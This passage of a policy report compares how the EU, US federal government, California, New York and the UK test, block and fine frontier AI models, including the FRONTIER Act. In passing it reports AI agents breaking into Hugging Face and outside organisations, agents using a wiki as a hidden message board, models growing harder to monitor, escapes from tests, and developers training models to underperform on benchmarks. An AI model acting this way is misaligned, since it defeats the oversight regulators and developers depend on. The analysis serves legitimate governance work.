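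Another explanation, from Just Security, is that the largest companies cooperate because they benefit. The order has the government design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, and limiting access to a few trusted partners could protect the leading companies from competition. OpenAI's policy staff have called for compulsory evaluations. This account and the coercion account can both be true, since a company may resent a delay to its own launch and still like a system that its smaller rivals can't see.

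OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the administration for a formal process in June because they disliked case-by-case decisions. Anthropic went further and wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power. It described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and there is no public evidence that they were a condition for getting Fable back.

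### What the government can do without a statute

An executive order cannot create new duties for companies unless Congress has granted the power to do so. Order 14409 cites no statute as authority for its testing scheme. Just Security expects courts would quickly block any attempt to turn the scheme into a compulsory permit system.

The Center for American Progress calls the June export controls a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create a licence. That may be right politically, but it is legally doubtful because the promise applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Those powers include the Commerce Department's authority over exports, so the department could act against Fable without relying on the order.

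Export control is a strong power but poorly suited to this purpose. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The rules do not stop a company from serving Americans. The June directive worked as a total ban only because Anthropic had no way to separate foreign nationals from Americans, and companies now have a strong reason to develop one. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises them to consider controls for checking users' nationality. With such checks, a similar directive would cut off foreign customers but leave the model on sale to Americans.

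Export controls also don't give the NSA access to a model for testing. De Mooy thinks the government could not force a company to hand one over without something like the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government can instead offer rewards, such as letting a company advertise that its model completed the review.

Developers have few legal protections under the order either. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not rely on it to sue if the government took 60 days instead of 30. The Brennan Center notes that the order doesn't settle what happens if time runs out before testing is finished, or if the government and the developer still disagree about a fix. On paper, the developer could release the model. De Mooy proposes making release the default at the end of a fixed period, unless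 the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

### One official sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. The order's wording is slightly less clear, because it refers to determining "the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which read literally covers only setting the threshold. But the order names nobody else to apply it, so the usual reading, that the director does both, is probably right.

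Mistakes are harder to find because the test is classified and the director has the final say. If a bug in the NSA's software stopped every model halfway through an attack, the director would see only failed attacks, and the models would seem less capable than they are. Nobody outside the classified process could examine the test. The director must consult other officials, but they cannot overrule the decision, and most of them are not specialists in testing AI.

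The federation proposes that the Defense Department choose outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment.

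This would probably catch technical errors but do less to counter political pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also pays for much of these centres' work, so the centres would be more independent of Anthropic or OpenAI than of the official whose test they were checking. Another assessment would also use up some of the 30 days. The federation considers this delay manageable because the centres already have contracts and cleared staff. Auditing the test once or twice a year, instead of reassessing every model, would reduce the delay further.

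The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This seems the easier change, because requiring a partner to run a regional power grid, for example, would reveal nothing about the test. Published criteria would also address the Center for American Progress's most alarming hypothetical, in which one political party gets a powerful model before an election and the other does not.

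### How much has to stay secret

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them to avoid designation. Publishing the tasks might also reveal which weaknesses in American systems the NSA worries about, or which techniques its hackers use.

The case for hiding the framework is much weaker than the case for hiding the benchmark, because the framework mostly contains procedures. The order classifies the benchmark but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold it "baffling", according to Fortune (2026), and objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy may also discourage companies that missed the briefing from opting in to a voluntary review they know so little about.

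De Mooy proposes combining a public screen with a classified test, as export-control rules have done for decades. Those rules specified the encryption key length, in bits, at which controls applied, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. For AI, officials could publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review, along with yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long it took and what they decided.

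Hacking skill is harder to measure than key length. Suppose the public rule required developers to report any model that completes a simulated attack like AISI's "Cooling Tower" at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt would escape the rule with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Requiring 30 attempts would cut that to about 0.1 per cent. A developer could still get a low score by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities, so the rule would need elicitation standards like those in the EU code. The NSA could still use its classified test to designate a model that the rule had missed, if it had access to the model.

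## What regulators can demand, stop or fine

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director can designate a model but can't fine the developer or take the model off the market. The European Commission can do both. California can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. In the UK, no regulator can stop a release because of what a model can do.

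### The EU's duties and powers

*Article 55* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and keep the model and its hardware secure.

The article contains no capability thresholds and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a model can break into a power grid, its developer still complies by properly assessing the risk and reducing it enough. To prove an infringement, the Commission would have to show that the assessment or the safeguards were inadequate.

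The Commission's powers, which it has had since 2 August 2026, are in four articles that its online edition of the Act sets out:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Article 91* | Request documents and other information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the possible fines |
| *Article 92* | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and request access to it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk; the AI Office must first consult a board of member states |
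| *Article 93* | Request compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; safeguards also require serious concern based on an evaluation |
| *Article 101* | Impose a fine | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The Act calls most of these steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the developer's lawyers wrote it.

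Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require logging to be switched off, so that the developer cannot see which tasks the testers use and then train its next model to handle them. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for such access.

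The Commission must consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, and excluding everyone who has had one would rule out many of the most experienced testers. Apollo Research, for example, has tested models for some frontier developers. One of its founders, Marius Hobbhahn, is among the 60 members of the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and the Commission can appoint panel members without a separate selection process.

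The first point of Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly not with Article 55, which includes the duty to test models. If a developer had tested its model badly, the Commission could not use this point to order better tests. It could instead run its own evaluation and require safeguards based on the results, or fine the developer for the infringement.

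The Commission could also restrict or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most extreme case, yet the relevant article of the AI Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission could therefore recall a model without evaluating it first. A court would probably still want strong evidence, because EU measures must be proportionate.

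Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A serious dispute seems most likely to end this way, since binding commitments produce safeguards without years in court.

### Procedure, emergencies and fines

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can see more of the file. For other measures, *Article 94* gives developers the rights in the EU's general product rules, including reasons for the decision and normally at least ten working days to respond. The Commission has five years to impose a fine.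 Each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also give the European Commission an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that seems justified at first sight.

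No other AI-specific rule in the three jurisdictions comes this close to a power to block a release in advance. A dangerous capability alone would not be enough, because an infringement must also be likely. A developer could also argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power in procedural rules, since none of the four articles mentions interim measures. No court has ruled on this question.

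The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30 per cent of turnover, though the Commission would have to keep the actual fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

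### What signing the code changes

Signing the EU code doesn't change a developer's legal duties, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission says in its guidelines it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Other developers can expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about their methods. Meta would be in this position with any systemic-risk model.

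A developer that signs the code can still be fined, although the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The code also makes some vague duties specific. For example, the duty to report incidents "without undue delay" becomes a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

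The Commission can also use a signatory's own documents as evidence against it. If a signatory released a model above a certain tier without the safeguards it had said in writing it would require, the Commission would have a much easier case.

### The first four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August, covered security and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

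Mätzler notes that these were "simple" requests. If a company doesn't answer one, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the company if it ignores that too. According to Cornelißen, the first requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is more serious. It concerns the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

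By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the problem AISI described in December.

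The inquiry may fail because of the Act's disputed exclusion for research. Constantin mentions lawyers who think this exclusion puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission can reply that *Article 55* covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. But the article applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, so this wording may not help if the Act does not cover the escaped model. The Commission would still be entitled to ask how a company secures the models it sells.

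OpenAI has also filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. But it isn't clear that misuse of a wiki was a "serious incident" under the Act, so OpenAI may have reported more than it had to.

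On 11 September Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission has not publicly done so, nor has it announced a fine or an Article 92 evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen, but it seems to have had the companies' consent. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos.

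The AI Office can gather information beyond what companies report. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee could use the whistleblower channel to warn the office about a model that no outsider has seen.

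### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model before they make it available, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Large developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far they used outside evaluators.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can share the reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will mostly have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, which the Office of Emergency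 Services must produce from 2027.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. The summaries are due every three months by default. The office could learn of a danger from them long before release, but SB 53 gives it no power to test the model or delay its launch.

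Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to one million dollars per violation. Violations include failing to file a required report, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Only large frontier developers can be fined, so a developer with revenue below 500 million dollars has duties under the law but faces no fine for breaching them.

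Because California doesn't test models, it depends heavily on insiders. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who doesn't work on safety but sees a worrying test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

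The best-known accusation under SB 53 so far is that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with "High" cyber capability. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had made the accusation. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. California does not appear to have announced any penalty. The dispute shows how much a case can depend on the wording of a company's framework, which the company can make clearer or vaguer in the next version.

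### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot be enforced yet. An office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and receive their reports. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

The Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's AI office may become more expert than its Californian counterpart because it deals only with AI, but developers will not need its approval to release a model. Neither state runs capability tests. A developer could truthfully report to both states that its model is dangerous and release it the same day, as long as it had followed its framework.

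### The United Kingdom

The UK has no single regulator for frontier models, but several of its regulators can impose large fines. The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue and ask a court to restrict access to a service. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot Grok. The Competition and Markets Authority can act against a company that misleads consumers.

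None of these powers depends on what a model is capable of. The Information Commissioner can act only on a problem with personal data, and Ofcom only on a service covered by the Online Safety Act. If a new model could take over a power grid but handled data lawfully and was advertised honestly, neither regulator would have grounds to stop it. Britain's network security rules put duties on the company that runs the grid, not the one that built the model.

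Criminal law comes slightly closer, because the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. But that belief would be hard to prove for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for ordinary work, and a prosecution would normally come after the model's release.

### A launch above the threshold

Suppose that in February 2027 an American developer with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars finds that an unreleased model exceeds the cyber threshold in the company's own framework. The framework requires safeguards that would take two months to build, but the company wants to launch without them in two weeks in the US, the EU and the UK. It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has signed the EU code, and has testing agreements with AISI and CAISI.

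| | Who must be told, and when | Who may test | Who may block | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office: notice of the model around the start of training, and a full report by release | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | The Commission, if the launch breaks the Act | 3% of turnover, here $600 million |
| California | The public, at release; the Office of Emergency Services, in its next summary of internal risks | No state body | Nobody under SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
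| New York | The public, at release | No state body | Nobody under the RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal government | Nobody | CAISI and the NSA, if the developer gives access | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department may be able to use export controls | No fine under the order |
| UK | Nobody | AISI, if the developer gives access | Nobody on capability grounds | No fine for the launch itself |

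Crossing the threshold is not an incident under any of these laws because nothing has happened yet, so the short reporting deadlines don't apply. In the EU, the developer would already have notified the Commission of the model, but the Commission might not learn of the test result until it received the full report at release. The code would bar the developer from going ahead if the risk failed the acceptance criteria. Launching anyway would be strong evidence that the developer had not reduced the risk as Article 55 requires.

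The Commission could order interim measures before the launch only if it learned of the plan in time, perhaps from a whistleblower. Otherwise it would have to restrict the model afterwards, which works for a model the developer hosts but not for weights that people have already downloaded. The developer could also launch in the US before the EU. That would delay the Commission's involvement but would not protect a European power grid from an attacker who used the American version.

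In California, the company could avoid a violation by changing its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could weaken the threshold, launch the model and publish its reasons a month later. If it launched without the safeguards and hadn't changed the framework, the Attorney General could sue. A penalty of one million dollars equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days.

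Even the EU's fine might not be enough of a deterrent. If the company expected the model to earn 500 million dollars a month, waiting two months for the safeguards would cost it a billion dollars, compared with a maximum fine of 600 million. It might also put its chance of receiving the full fine at only one in five, which would make the expected fine 120 million. The Commission's power to take the model off the market is therefore more important than its power to fine, because withdrawal removes the income that made the early launch attractive.

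The federal government could do something similar under the export rules, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but it has published no standard for when it would. The company would have good reason to warn officials before the launch, even though no law requires it. In the UK, the company could tell AISI nothing. If someone later used the model in an attack, victims in any of these places might sue, and the company's test result would be damaging evidence.

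### Strong powers and close cooperation

AISI has no power to compel anyone, but it has probably learned more about unreleased models through cooperation than the AI Office has. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, which has had its full powers for only four months, while AISI has been testing models for three years.

Cooperation works best when the developer wants to fix the problem. In the case above, the developer already knows about the problem and has decided to launch, so another test by AISI would change little. Cooperation can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, as when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI in September.

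The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence so far that formal powers make a difference. Before August, the office would have had to accept whatever documents the companies chose to provide. When it found them insufficient this autumn, it could demand more. This is a modest gain, and it came after the incidents, but AISI could not have demanded more documents.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

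The second request seems more urgent than the first. The Commission has good reasons to be slow to recall a model, since a recall would also hurt the European companies that have built products on it, and a mistake would make the next recall harder to defend in court. Those reasons don't apply to testing. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, so the Commission will probably need outside experts for a thorough evaluation, and its new rules let it appoint them. Until it appoints them, a developer that withholds a bad result has less to fear from the Commission's powers than the size of the fines suggests.

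## How the definitions are revised, and proposals to reassign the power

Training compute has been growing so fast that a fixed threshold covers a different group of models within two years. Every regime has a way to revise its definitions, but so far only New York's legislature and the developers are known to have changed any.

### Changing the EU's lines

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the compute thresholds by "delegated act" when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power the legislature has given it. Article 52 allows it to update the criteria for designating individual models, also by delegated act.

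Before adopting the act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. At recent growth rates, the largest training run would roughly double in size during a six-month objection period.

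The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet, although it is reviewing the threshold. A delegated act can't change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3. For that, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Act, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it.

The four risks specified in the EU code should be easier to revise. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews of the code "as appropriate", and the Act sets no deadline for them. The AI Office and a board of member states then assess whether the code is adequate. But developers sign the code voluntarily, so a much stricter version could lose signatories.

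The Digital Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when governments want it to. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law the following summer. It changed little for general-purpose models, keeping the 10²⁵ threshold, the definition of systemic risk and the duty to test. The main change was to supervision. The Commission's proposal made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. That lets one authority examine the model together with its tools and safeguards, but it gives more work to an office with a small safety staff.

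### Changing the American lines

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass and the governor sign. A bill passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028.

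"Catastrophic risk" is not among the three definitions. The department therefore has no duty to examine whether the law should cover AI help for human hackers, although the legislature could consider this on its own.

| Line | Who starts a change | Who approves it | Time needed | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | Apparently not |
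| EU definition of systemic risk | Commission | Parliament and the Council | Under a year for the Omnibus, over three for the original Act | No |
| EU code's specified risks | AI Office, with developers and experts | AI Office and member states assess the result | No fixed period | Apparently not |
| California's model and developer definitions | Department of Technology recommends; legislators propose | Legislature and governor | About a year after a report | No |
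| New York's definition of harm | Legislature or governor | Both | Nine months from first passage to amendment | Yes, in March 2026 |
| NSA's classified threshold | NSA director | NSA director, after consultation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Developer | Developer | Days or weeks | Often |

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law that would take several of these decisions away from the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes two main changes to who does the checking.

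The draft would establish CAISI by statute and authorise 100 million dollars a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current allocation. Congress would still have to approve the money each year. CAISI could pay technical experts above the normal government pay scale, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, so CAISI would stay under political control.

CAISI would also license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would audit developers with revenue above $500 million. These auditors would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. SB 53 requires only that developers follow their frameworks.

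The House Science Committee separately advanced a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June. The regulatory part of the draft became its own bill in July.

### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the licensing role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

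| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
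| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test would cover some companies that SB 53's revenue test misclassifies. A start-up that had spent three billion dollars on its models would count as large if it had earned 60 million, but not if it had sold nothing.

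The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is strange, because the bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would make sense to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. The EU's procedure allows changes in both directions. The bill requires a review every two years. At the recent rate, the largest training runs would grow 16- to 25-fold in that time.

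#### A wider definition of harm

The bill uses California's casualty and damage figures but changes the list of events. It covers a model that helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon", if the help is not publicly available. This would cover much of the hacking by humans that California's law leaves out. But the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, so it is unclear whether it would cover a model that helps a novice attack a power grid with stolen passwords and no malicious software.

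Loss of control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. If a model escaped from a test and did nothing afterwards, its developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours. SB 53 would usually not require a report in that case.

The bill would still let developers set their own capability thresholds, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including for how developers identify those thresholds. The bill would not require the Under Secretary to specify a level of capability.

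Licensed auditors would apply a cost-benefit standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of 50 billion dollars and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster costing 10 trillion. The expected loss is 10 billion, so the model passes. A further safeguard costing 100 million dollars might halve the chance of disaster and save 5 billion on average, yet the standard, read literally, would not require it. The result would also depend heavily on the estimate of the benefits, and the developer would supply much of the evidence for that estimate.

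#### How the licensed audits would work

An applicant for a licence would submit its tests and methods to the Under Secretary and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once hired, it would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine the risks of models that a company uses only internally.

The auditor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This is an improvement on METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could edit first. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have to report it within seven days. If the auditor thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

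The developer would choose and pay its auditor. The Under Secretary could revoke an auditor's licence if it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". The bill would therefore protect even careless auditors, which goes well beyond the limit on liability that most firms would need to afford to audit a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage.

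#### The emergency power

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the US government explicit power to stop a model because of what it can do.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A model could therefore be offline for more than twice as long as Claude Fable 5 was in June before any judge examined the evidence.

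Violating the order would carry a fine of up to 10 million dollars a day. The fine alone might not stop the developer of a model that earned 500 million dollars a month, or about 16 million a day, but the prospect of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation probably would. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it by distillation.

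The definition of "imminent" is a weak point in the bill's drafting. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, a model could pose a present risk for years without any disaster being close. A court would probably expect more urgency, but the Secretary could act before a court ruled.

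The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would not necessarily have prevented the June export controls. Officials could have cited concern about foreign access to hacking tools rather than a catastrophe, and the bill would have left their export powers intact. The bill could therefore encourage officials to describe a danger as less serious than they believed.

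### Federal preemption of state laws

Under the US constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a whole subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order could not repeal SB 53, which took effect a few weeks later.

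In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would preempt state AI laws. In its framework, it described AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, and would still control their own use of AI.

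The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have displaced AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so much state law.

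The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its purpose isn't to assess catastrophic risk.

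The state definitions of catastrophic risk would remain in law, but few duties would depend on them. California could still recommend updates every year, but only Congress could change the operative federal definition. State attorneys general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue under the federal law. Federal penalties could be much higher than California's, at up to a million dollars for each day of a violation.

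The July text has two problems that matter more than how long its preemption lasts. First, it doesn't define "new". If the word covers only obligations that states create after the federal law, SB 53 would survive, contrary to the sponsors' stated aim. Second, if the word also covers existing laws, preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. Until that deadline, neither the states nor the federal government could require a framework from them. Congress could fix both problems in a sentence or two.

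A national standard would spare developers from following several sets of definitions and deadlines, but states could no longer correct a federal mistake. New York rewrote its definition of harm in nine months, and there is no evidence that Congress would act as quickly.

### The rival House plans after the midterms

The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. No committee appears to have voted on the bill since.

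Two competing plans came out on 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

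The plans have much in common, but they differ on state rules. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning California could keep or strengthen its own rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Little time remains for either plan, because bills lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the committees would have to start again. Until Congress legislates, the state definitions remain the only statutory ones in the US.

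### The promised British bill

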